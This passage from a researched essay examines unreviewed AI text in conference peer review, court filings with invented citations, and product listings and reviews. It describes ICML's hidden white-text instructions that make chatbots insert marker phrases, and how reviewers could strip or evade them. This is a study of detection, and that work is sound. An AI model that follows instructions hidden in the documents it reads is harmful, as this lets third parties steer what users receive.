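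Rao and colleagues avoid this by first counting how often any citation on the list appears at the start of any review, without looking at which citation belongs to which paper. They then use the bound

chance of at least one false accusation ≤ number of appearances / number of possible marks

If 50 human reviews happened to open with a citation from the list, the chance of any false accusation (the family-wise error rate) would be at most 50/109,989, or about 0.05%. If listed citations appear too often, the method excludes the reviews or marks responsible until the bound is low enough, and only then checks for the hidden marks.

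In experiments with chatbots of the time, 98.6% of generated reviews contained the hidden citation when the instruction was in white text. More than 94% of marked reviews kept their mark after another language model paraphrased them. The test produced no false positives on more than 10,000 reviews.

ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, used a version of this method in 2026. Its Policy A banned reviewers from using language models at all, while its Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish the review. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A. For each submission, the organisers chose two phrases from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction to include both in the review. The chance of choosing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion.

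Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers contained the marks. A person checked each one to make sure the reviewer had not simply found the hidden instruction and mentioned it. The organisers estimated a one in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one Policy A review.

ICML deleted the 795 reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing on behalf of their own submissions, because the conference requires each submission to have an author nominated as a reviewer. ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the marks. The remaining flagged reviewers either used a chatbot for only some of their reviews or escaped detection on the others.

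The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but this is a minimum, because the total includes reviews written under Policy B, which ICML did not count as violations, and because the method misses a great deal. Agarwal and colleagues write that the marks were public knowledge for almost the entire review period and that a reviewer could easily remove them. In their tests, most models followed the instruction over 80% of the time, so a chatbot would sometimes ignore it. They think the marks may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who gave the PDF to a chatbot and copied its answer.

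The reviewers' own admissions support this. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an anonymous survey that 1,486 people answered after the conference. Of those working under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a language model. If the ban applied to half of ICML's 17,000 reviewers, the marks caught about 6% of that half. The gap between these figures overstates how many unread reviews escaped detection, because asking a chatbot to explain an equation or correct a sentence also broke the rule and wouldn't normally leave a mark. People who answered the survey may also differ from those who didn't.

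### AI-worded and AI-judged reviews

Agarwal and colleagues stress that a mark shows only that the reviewer used a language model at some point while writing the review. That violates Policy A, but it isn't necessarily a lapse in checking. In an AI-worded review, a person reads the paper and forms an opinion, and the model puts it into prose. In an AI-judged review, the model decides what is wrong with the paper. Only an AI-judged review replaces the human check, and neither kind of test can reliably distinguish it from an AI-worded one.

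| What the reviewer does | Who judges the paper | Style detector | Hidden mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a review and has AI polish it without seeing the paper | Reviewer | Occasionally labels it AI-generated | Absent |
| Reads the paper, then gives a chatbot the PDF and notes to expand | Mostly the reviewer | May label it AI-generated | Likely to appear |
| Gives a chatbot the PDF and submits the answer | AI | Nearly always labels it AI-generated | Likely to appear |
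| Asks a chatbot for its opinion and rewrites it from scratch | AI | Probably labels it human | Probably absent |

The last reviewer is the most worrying, because someone who rewrites a chatbot's opinion can pass both tests without having read the paper. But a conscientious reviewer who uploads the PDF with detailed notes may fail both.

A reviewer can also move from one kind to the other unintentionally. Saha and colleagues found that if reviewers upload the paper when asking for polish, or don't tell the model to preserve the content, the model may add new points. Detectors flagged reviews polished this way significantly more often. If the reviewer doesn't compare the polished version with the draft, the authors may have to answer a criticism that no person made.

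Under ICML's Policy B, reviewers could ask a chatbot clarifying questions and use it to search for related work and polish their final text. They could not ask it to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or suggest questions for the authors. ICML suggested that reviewers write down their overall judgement and the three main reasons for it outside the chatbot before asking for help with the wording. Under both policies, reviewers had to read the whole paper apart from appendices.

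In the survey that Dudík describes, 36.5% of reviewers under Policy B admitted at least one prohibited use. This is arguably better evidence of lapses than the 22.5% under Policy A, because Policy B permitted the most innocent uses. But it also prohibited asking AI for a summary before reading the paper carefully, so the 36.5% can't be taken as the share of reviewers who let AI judge the paper.

The organisers acknowledged in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) that allowing polishing would make violations harder to find, because it rules out certain detection tools. They allowed it anyway because of two surveys of earlier reviewers, which drew 224 replies from 1,600 invitations. About 70% of respondents said they were likely to use AI for polishing, and about 40% said that a ban on writing help would hamper them and might lead them to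 stop reviewing. With so few replies these figures are rough, but a conference with 24,000 papers would struggle if it lost many reviewers. Polishing also helps reviewers who know the subject well but find it hard to write in English.

In May 2026 Fichtl and colleagues examined the rules on reviewers' use of AI at 63 leading AI conferences and 48 leading medical journals. Half of the conferences allowed limited use, and 21% prohibited AI use. Among the journals, 58% prohibited it. Of the 18 journals that allowed some use, 15 did not let reviewers upload the manuscript. This rule protects the authors' confidentiality and makes it harder for reviewers to delegate their judgement to AI.

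ICML randomly assigned some reviewers to the two policies to test whether the permissive one, Policy B, changed the results. According to Dudík, it had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, and made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer. Language models score papers generously, so if delegation had been widespread only under Policy B, scores there should have been higher. But reviewers in both groups broke the rules, so their actual use of AI may have differed much less than the policies did. The experiment shows that allowing limited help did little harm compared with a ban that some reviewers broke, but not how reviews would look if nobody used AI.

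Observing what reviewers ask a chatbot to do would be more informative. NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment*, planned for 2026, will record every exchange between consenting reviewers and a language model, and area chairs will assess the finished reviews without knowing how the reviewers worked. The logs should show whether a reviewer asked the model to improve a paragraph or to find the paper's weaknesses. Volunteers may behave better than usual because they know the conference is recording them.

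### The quality of AI reviews

All this would matter less if AI reviewed papers as well as people do. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, argue that AI now reviews them better. They compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that journal editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews scored higher on every measure they could construct.

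The computational biologist Heng Li disagrees in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), objecting that the study used ChatGPT to judge reviews by another language model, and that such models make similar judgments. Former editors also chose between the reviews, but Li doubts that they could assess scientific depth without having read the papers as closely as the authors or reviewers had. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because editors use reviews to make decisions about papers they haven't studied closely. They might still prefer a fluent review to a correct one.

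Studies in which people compared AI and human reviews have had mixed results. In one of two that King and Worthington cite, human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria, without knowing which reviews were AI-written. Li cites a third study, in which authors preferred human reviews in everything except clarity and politeness.

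In the largest trial, at the AAAI conference in 2026, each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. Li reports that authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human reviews. They said the AI reviews' main faults were weak judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length.

Fichtl and colleagues found a similar combination of strengths and faults. GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers averaged about 3,400 words, compared with 450 for human reviews. They covered about half of the weaknesses that the human reviewers collectively identified, while a single human review covered about a quarter of those the other reviewers raised. Much of this advantage came from length, since it largely disappeared when the researchers compared equal numbers of criticisms. GPT-5 was also much less able than human reviewers to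 separate good papers from bad. Human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.5 points higher on average than rejected ones, but GPT-5 scored them only 0.9 points higher, and the other two models gave both groups almost the same scores. An AI review can therefore list real problems and still give a nearly useless recommendation, though newer models may do better.

Even if an AI review is good, a reviewer shouldn't submit it unread, because the editor will treat it as an independent expert's opinion. If three reviewers give the same paper to similar chatbots, the editor may mistake one opinion for three. Liang and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2023, when reviews that closely resembled others of the same paper had a higher share of AI text. At AAAI, by contrast, the editors knew which review came from AI and still had the human ones.

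AI can also help reviewers while humans still do the checking. *Gen-Review* (Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers of ICLR 2025 had a language model suggest improvements to some reviewers' drafts, and 27% of those reviewers updated their reviews. Even Li accepts that this kind of feedback is useful.

Li is mainly concerned about ordinary journal reviewing, in which authors must answer every comment. AAAI did not require this for its AI reviews, and Li found no study that had tested AI reviews under this realistic condition. Sending an AI review without reading it takes a few minutes, but the authors may have to spend days replying to it. For one paper Li reviewed, the AI review had more than 30 bullet points.

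## Invented cases in court filings

Courts have produced many public accounts of how unchecked AI text got past the people responsible for it, because a judge who suspects that a lawyer never read a cited case can order the lawyer to explain, and can impose a penalty if the explanation isn't good enough. In peer review, an author can do little about a reviewer who seems not to have read the paper except complain to the editor.

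In United States federal courts, Rule 11 makes checking a formal duty. A lawyer who signs and files a motion or brief in a civil case certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law supports the legal arguments or there is a serious case for changing it. The duty is the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote the draft. People who represent themselves must also sign their filings and certify the same thing.

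A lawyer can sign a filing without looking anything up, so a signature is only nominal review. But it identifies one person who claimed to have checked, which a scientific paper with five authors does not.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

The first well-known breach involving a chatbot came in a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. The claimant's lawyers, at the New York firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, had to oppose a motion to dismiss. Their research subscription gave them little access to federal decisions, so one of them asked ChatGPT. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The lawyer who did the research was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, who had not read the cases, signed the filing.

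Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions. When they and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

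The lawyers' response to the challenge is more damning than the original citations. When they filed, they may have assumed that a research tool would return real cases. The challenge gave them a specific reason to look the cases up elsewhere, but they went back to the chatbot.

Castel attached the *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as a warning, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, then imported the fake opinion's full text and linked its citations, some of them to other fake cases. Both databases removed the text within days.

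### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin is a French lawyer who teaches at HEC Paris, a business school. In April 2025, while discussing the limits of language models, he realised that there was little data on how often they had misled courts, and he began to collect cases. He normally adds a case to his database only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that someone relied on material an AI system made up, but he includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. Most entries involve invented cases, though he also records false quotations and real cases cited for points they do not support.

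Charlotin finds decisions for the database through reader tips, targeted searches and automated extraction (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). On 25 May 2025, the database had 116 cases from 12 countries (Willison, 2025). It had 712 that December, when Charlotin was adding five or six a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The total reached 1,455 in May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November.

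A fabricated citation becomes an entry only if somebody notices it, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin can find that decision. If a judge ignores a dubious citation and decides the case on other grounds, or a lawyer quietly withdraws it, Charlotin has nothing to record. The law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out in *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw.

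Separate counts support Volokh's point. In early June 2026, Charlotin had counted about 720 federal cases, while Lexis had put a warning on 673 and Westlaw on 645. For state courts, the figures were about 340, 216 and 152. The counts agree fairly well for federal courts but poorly for state courts, whose decisions are harder to obtain, so there are probably many state cases that none of them includes.

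The fabricated references in the collections of flawed papers survived every stage of review before publication. Charlotin's database records fabricated cases that the filer missed but the opposing side or the court caught, so it contains almost no citations that everyone missed.

### Lawyers and people representing themselves

Most of the decisions concern people without lawyers. In November 2026, Hicks put the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800, a little over a third of the newest total. In the United States, about 60% of the decisions involved people without lawyers and 40% involved lawyers as of June. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classified 64 of 100 British entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18 as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, warns that his list includes suspected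 and disputed cases, so an entry does not prove that anyone used AI.

A fabricated case should be interpreted differently when the person who filed it has no legal training. A lawyer knows that cases have to be looked up and usually has a database for doing so. Someone representing themselves may not know that chatbots invent cases, and may be unable to afford Westlaw. One Canadian tribunal said that checking requires only "a simple search", but Canada has a free database that covers every jurisdiction, and American courts cannot assume that checking is so easy.

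For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn), Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University looked up the firms in 114 American cases from the database that involved lawyers or paralegals. The cases ran from June 2023 to early October 2025. Some involved more than one firm, so there were 129 in total, including two government offices.

| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
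| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–1,000 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical offender is a lawyer in a solo or small practice who represents a plaintiff and uses ChatGPT. This accurately describes the 114 cases, but it doesn't show that small firms check less well, because the analysis lacks their share of all filings. If small firms also wrote 90% of all filings, their error rate per filing would be the same as everyone else's, but if they wrote 60%, it would be six times as high.

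Some of the difference is probably real, because lawyers who work alone have no junior colleague to check citations and often have cheaper research subscriptions. But firm size may also affect who gets caught, since large firms may be better at settling an embarrassing mistake before a judge writes about it.

The finding about ChatGPT has the same weakness, since ChatGPT was also the most widely used chatbot. Only 34 of the 114 cases identified a tool. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved AI tools from Westlaw, whose customers might reasonably expect its citations to be real.

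### How many filings could have contained an invented case?

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, calculates a simple rate. It divides some 40 million American cases filed since January 2023 by about 955 documented cases of AI hallucinations, which gives one in 41,000. But nobody used AI in most of those 40 million cases, and many of them probably never involved a written legal argument. Crotty's calculation for scientific papers had the same problem.

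A better denominator would be the number of filings that people wrote with AI. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, estimated this for people who sue in federal court without a lawyer. Their cases rose from 11.33% of civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after, and reached 22.3% by the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year.

Cohen-Sasson then analysed the text of 12,842 complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit, in two categories where the increase was especially large. He ranked each complaint on three features typical of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. He flagged a complaint if its average rank was above the 75th percentile. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored that high, so he subtracted the share flagged before ChatGPT from the share flagged after. The net increase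 was 9.8 percentage points overall, with 13.9 points among free-form complaints and 4.3 points among those on standard court forms.

Self-represented plaintiffs filed about 70,000 federal civil cases between ChatGPT's release and September 2025. If AI wrote 9.8% of their complaints, that is about 7,000 complaints. Charlotin's database had 160 American cases involving people without lawyers when Pfefferkorn downloaded it in October 2025, equal to about 2% of 7,000. The comparison is rough because the 160 include cases from state courts and cases involving defendants, and most invented cases probably appear in later briefs rather than in complaints. Still, 2% is about a thousand times Clio's figure, so the estimated rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator.

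Even the 2% figure measures only how often filers were caught. Cohen-Sasson found more legal citations in the flagged complaints, with a median of 6.0 per thousand words compared with 4.4 in the others, but did not check whether the cited cases existed. Flagged complaints were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (48% of closed cases compared with 39%), so in many of them no opposing lawyer may ever have had a reason to check the citations.

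Other estimates of AI use in court vary widely. Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, whose study *Pro Se Automation* documents a similar rise in self-representation, ran 1,600 randomly chosen court documents through Pangram's detector. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* used filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI text and found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California. It also found that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

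### Error rates before anyone checks

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often chatbots invent cases. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The requests resembled filings that had got people into trouble. The researchers then looked up more than 8,000 citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the reference led to a case with a different name.

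GPT-3.5 hallucinated around 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document and chose more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

A small rate per citation can mean a large leak rate per document. If a brief has n citations and each has the same independent probability p of being hallucinated, then

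probability of at least one hallucinated citation = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at GPT-4o's best rate, and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. The true figures would be somewhat lower, because hallucinations probably cluster in documents on obscure subjects. But a lawyer who files an unchecked 20-citation brief from a model like GPT-5.1 is still taking a considerable risk.

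Liu and colleagues also compiled more than 1,000 real filings with hallucinated citations, partly from Charlotin's database. Someone had already found a problem in each of these cases, so they can't show how common such filings are either. Nobody seems to have published a study that looks up every citation in a random sample of filings, as auditors have done with scientific papers. Shah and Levy used a random sample, but they tested only the prose.

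Such a study would be feasible, though laborious. CourtListener, a free archive of court records, has a service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. Some of the flagged citations will be real. When Liu and colleagues tested AI programs as citation checkers, 132 of the genuine citations in their test were missing from CourtListener's lookup. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 25%, so people would have to recheck the results in a commercial database.

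The audit would also need filings from before ChatGPT for comparison. GPT-5 found more than ten typing errors in the citations and quotations of appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021. One lawyer typed volume 216 instead of 276. A program that only looked up the reference would report a mismatch, even though the lawyer may have read the case.

### What lawyers say went wrong

The explanations that judges demand show where checking failed. A lawyer facing a fine would rather admit to haste than to deceit, so these explanations are not neutral evidence, but a judge can sometimes test them. In one English insolvency case, a junior solicitor had taken from a chatbot a quotation from a statute that did not exist. The judge read the solicitor's exchange with the chatbot before warning that such tools could be wholly unreliable, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати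 показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (2026).

In many cases, nobody opened the cited decisions. Liu and colleagues list several lawyers who told courts they had lacked time to check carefully. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, mentions an October 2026 case in which the author of some filings admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Cronkite News (2025) reported that an Arizona lawyer's appeal over social security benefits cited 19 cases, 12 of which the judge found "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Three of them carried the initials of real Arizona judges. Anyone who tried to read the cases would have noticed, so this lawyer can't have checked most of the list.

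At larger firms, checking can fail when one person hands work to another. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute from 2025, a lawyer at the firm Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief. He sent the outline to K&L Gates, a firm with more than 1,000 lawyers, without saying how he had produced it, and lawyers there used it in the brief. The retired judge supervising the matter found that nobody at either firm had checked the research before filing. After he questioned two citations, the lawyers removed them and submitted a new version that still contained other AI errors. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

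Extra readers help only if at least one of them believes that checking is their job. The lawyers at K&L Gates presumably thought that Ellis George had read the cases. MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem*, advice from a law firm, attributes such failures at large firms to not making one person responsible for checking citations.

Corrections can be as careless as the original filing. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not appear in the cases he had cited. He deleted the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place. He headed the AI subcommittee at a firm that had its own AI rules and had trained over 200 staff. The judge fined him $2,500 but did not penalise the firm. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that an Alabama lawyer who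 had cited an invented case promised that it would not happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

Both men must have known about the risk, so warnings and training can't be enough on their own. Two cases don't show how many other lawyers these measures helped, though.

Some lawyers can't explain the error. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court referred a lawyer for possible discipline because her brief in a criminal appeal cited two fictitious cases. She admitted that she had not checked it sufficiently but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part. The court did not establish where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a tracker of AI incidents still listed the case and named generative AI as the system responsible. The entry may be a false positive for AI use, even though it records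 a real lapse in checking.

Requiring more certificates may not help much, because a lawyer who signs one without checking can easily sign another. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules so that filings must include a verification that the cited authorities exist. The National Law Review argues that disclosure and certification requirements of all kinds are failing, because they don't change lawyers' behaviour and invented cases keep appearing. The continuing cases don't prove this, since there might have been more without the rules.

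### Judges and prosecutors

Judges, who are supposed to catch these errors, have also made them. In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors, including false quotations. In later letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine. Both said the orders had gone out without their chambers' usual review.

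In a Georgia divorce dispute, citations to cases that apparently did not exist got past both the opposing side and the judge, and the trial court relied on them in an order. The winning side's lawyer seems to have drafted the order for the judge to sign. A three-judge appeals panel vacated it in June 2025. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes the order as apparently the first known ruling in favour of someone who seemed to be relying on AI-generated citations. We know about it only because the losing side appealed, which many people can't afford to do.

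In England, a senior prosecutor used an invented case to help justify continuing the prosecution of a child. The boy was 11 at the time of the alleged offence and is now 14. His solicitors had asked the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) to reconsider the decision to charge him. On 21 April 2026, the prosecutor decided to continue, and her written reasons referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 Court of Appeal decision. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) sets out these dates from the High Court's judgment.

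The CPS disclosed the record to the boy's lawyers on 7 October, and they discovered that the cited case did not exist. The prosecutor replied that she had meant a real decision from 15 years earlier. Two High Court judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome. The *Guardian* understood that the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

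If so, the prosecutor may not have thought she was using AI. Search engines now put AI-generated answers above their ordinary results, and someone in a hurry can copy a case name from one without opening a chatbot. This could also explain how a lawyer can honestly deny using AI to write a brief that contains an invented case.

The CPS said its rules already required a person to check AI output, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026). A second official, the Chief Crown Prosecutor, had also approved this decision, but was presumably judging whether to prosecute, much as a peer reviewer judges an argument without looking up its references. This was the CPS's second such error that year. In February, it had admitted that one of its lawyers cited nonexistent decisions in an extradition case.

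### Why the count grew

Charlotin's total increased twentyfold between May 2025 and November 2026, partly because the database was only a month old at the start and cases were still being collected. The dates of the decisions are more informative. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* counts the database's American decisions involving lawyers by year: 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

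Greater use of AI must explain some of this. The share of court documents with AI text rose steeply in Shah and Levy's sample, and many more people now sue without a lawyer. But greater use alone doesn't easily explain a fifteenfold rise among lawyers in one year, unless very few of them used AI for research in 2024. The default version of ChatGPT may also have become less reliable between mid-2024 and late 2025, as Liu and colleagues found.

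Judges have also become more attentive. A writer for the legal blog Above the Law argues that courts now penalise mistakes they used to overlook, and that before ChatGPT a wrong citation or quotation seldom led a judge to mention Rule 11. This is plausible for misquoted sentences and wrong page numbers but less convincing for cases that don't exist, because law clerks looked up citations long before 2022 and a missing case would have puzzled them then too. Liu and colleagues found a made-up citation in a 2009 decision, but they describe such fabrications as rare before language models.

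Easier checking could raise or lower the count. A free lookup helps judges and opposing lawyers find invented cases, which adds entries to the database, but it also helps whoever wrote the brief remove them before filing. Charlotin himself has developed an automated reference checker.

Most of the growth in invented cases up to early 2026 was probably real, while much of the growth in lesser errors may be due to judges paying closer attention. The latest figures suggest a decline. According to Robert, Charlotin had recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. He mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

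Some of that decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The quarterly figures imply that about 1,400 of the cases now in the database date from before April 2026. But on 3 April, OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) put the total at just over 1,200, and Charlotin said the rate was still increasing. So he must have added up to 200 of those cases later. If most of them were recent decisions, his first-quarter count at the time was little more than half what it is now. Late additions could eventually bring the third quarter level with the second too, but the drop since October looks too large for them to explain all of it.

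The kind of error is also changing. Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database by October, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support. Someone has to read these authorities to find the error, because a lookup would show only that they exist.

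## Product listings, customer reviews and automated websites

A product listing, unlike a court filing, is not signed by a person who claims to have checked it, and a seller with thousands of products can publish listings that nobody has read. *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names* (Tangermann, January 2024) described a chest of drawers on Amazon whose name began "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request" and later mentioned OpenAI's use policy. The listing gave it two drawers, but the picture showed three.

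A simple search on Amazon turned up similar notices on an outdoor sofa, a bicycle pannier and a bamboo lounger. The description of a set of chairs still contained the chatbot's placeholders for uses of the product, "[task 1], [task 2], and [task 3]". In the listing for a hose, the chatbot had refused the task because it required trademarked brand names. The seller presumably wanted famous names in the text so that more shoppers would find the listing.

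### How a refusal becomes a product name

FOPEAS, the brand behind the drawers, also sold boat compasses, corn cob strippers and pelvic floor strengtheners. Many such brands seem to resell other manufacturers' goods, and they need text for large numbers of unrelated products. According to *Sorry I cannot fulfill this request* (2024), from the trade publication ChannelX, bulk sellers were generating thousands of titles and descriptions with AI and posting them all without catching the errors.

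Nobody has published the software behind these listings, but it could be very simple. A program could take each row of a spreadsheet, prompt a language model for a title, and copy the output into the title field, even if the output is a refusal.

Some of the names fit this explanation particularly well. In *AI bots are everywhere now. These telltale words give them away* (2024), a story reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, The Washington Post reported finding a weightlifting accessory whose title was an apology for being unable to write a title "without additional information". A person typing the request would probably notice that they had forgotten to name the product, while a program working through rows of product data would probably submit the request even if the name was missing.

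Amazon removed the listings that Futurism and other websites had reported, and said it was "further enhancing our systems". About a week later, the Post searched and found others, which Amazon also removed. Amazon had no rule against AI text in listings, but it required a title to identify the product. Tangermann had asked whether anyone at Amazon reviews the products on its site, but the company did not answer this in its statement.

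Amazon introduced its own AI tools for writing listings at the end of 2023 and later extended them to whole spreadsheets of products. The titles from January 2024 mention OpenAI, so they probably came from other software. Amazon reports that more than 900,000 sellers have used its tools and that they accept the generated text with little or no editing about 90% of the time. Amazon presents this as a success, and many of the sellers may have read the text and found nothing to change, but the 90% would also include any listings that sellers accepted without reading. Amazon's *Use generative AI to automate product listing creation* only recommends that sellers review the text thoroughly before they publish it.

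### No rate for listings

Nobody seems to have measured how often product listings contain traces. The closest figure comes from ChannelX, which noticed one refusal among the titles of an eBay seller with 360,000 listings. One in 360,000 can't be used as a leak rate, because ChannelX was looking for a single phrase and we don't know how many of the titles came from a chatbot. The seller may also have deleted other refusals earlier.

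The size of the catalogue is better evidence of lapsed oversight than the single error. Reading all 360,000 titles at ten seconds each would take one person 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. A seller with that many listings almost certainly publishes most of them unread, whether or not any contains a trace.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated that the share of AI text in press releases on two large distribution services, PRWeb and PRNewswire, levelled off at around 15%. The same method gave 2–3% for the period before ChatGPT, which must be false positives. Companies usually have a reason to read their own press releases, since journalists may quote them, so a high AI share doesn't necessarily mean that as much text goes out unread as in a bulk seller's catalogue.

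### Customer reviews

Leftover chatbot phrases appeared in Amazon's customer reviews before they appeared in its product names. In 2023, CNBC found reviews apparently written by chatbots on products such as waist trainers, car batteries and children's textbooks. One review of maternity clothes, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI-Generated Amazon Reviews Are Beginning to Spread*, began "As an AI language model, I don't have a body". Vice reported that people could find such reviews by searching for "as an AI language model", the method that Cabanac and others used for journal articles.

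A trace in a review doesn't prove that the review is fake. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reports that Amazon and Trustpilot, a business review website, allow customers to use AI to help write reviews. Some people use it because English is not their first language. However, a chatbot asked to correct a customer's English would be unlikely to mention that it has no body. It seems more likely that someone asked it to invent the experience of wearing the clothes.

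Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for the effects of AI without trying to identify AI text, because they found no conclusive evidence that it can be reliably identified from its wording. They used 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. Trustpilot marks a review as verified if it can link it to a confirmed purchase or experience, so fake reviews should mostly be unverified. They compared how verified and unverified reviews changed in the week after OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model.

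Unverified reviews became more negative than verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. New models caused most of the effect, and price cuts caused little. Lerman and colleagues think firms may be using AI to attack their competitors, and point out that Trustpilot, which removes about 6% of reviews as fake, may be better at catching firms that praise themselves. Alternatively, real customers may have used the new models to write complaints they would otherwise not have bothered with. The method detects only changes around particular dates, so it can't show what share of reviews AI writes, let alone how many of them a person read before posting.

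Customers also report traces in the products they buy. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. In 4.4% of the reviews, the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI (13 of only 37 reviews) and no more than 5.7% in any other category.

Some of these reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. Others gave evidence, such as chatbot responses left in the text or an author who did not seem to exist. Complaints with such evidence were concentrated in a few self-published books about generative AI. Self-published books don't need an editor's approval, so buyers may have been the first to read these closely.

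The 4.4% is a share of complaints, not of books, and Dibia deliberately collected more of the harshest reviews. Even a well-founded complaint may do little to warn other buyers. The book that attracted the most suspicion had an average rating of 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship.

### The fox8 botnet

The most careful study based on leftover phrases concerns social media. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter posts from October 2022 to April 2023 for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found it in 12,226 posts by 9,112 accounts.

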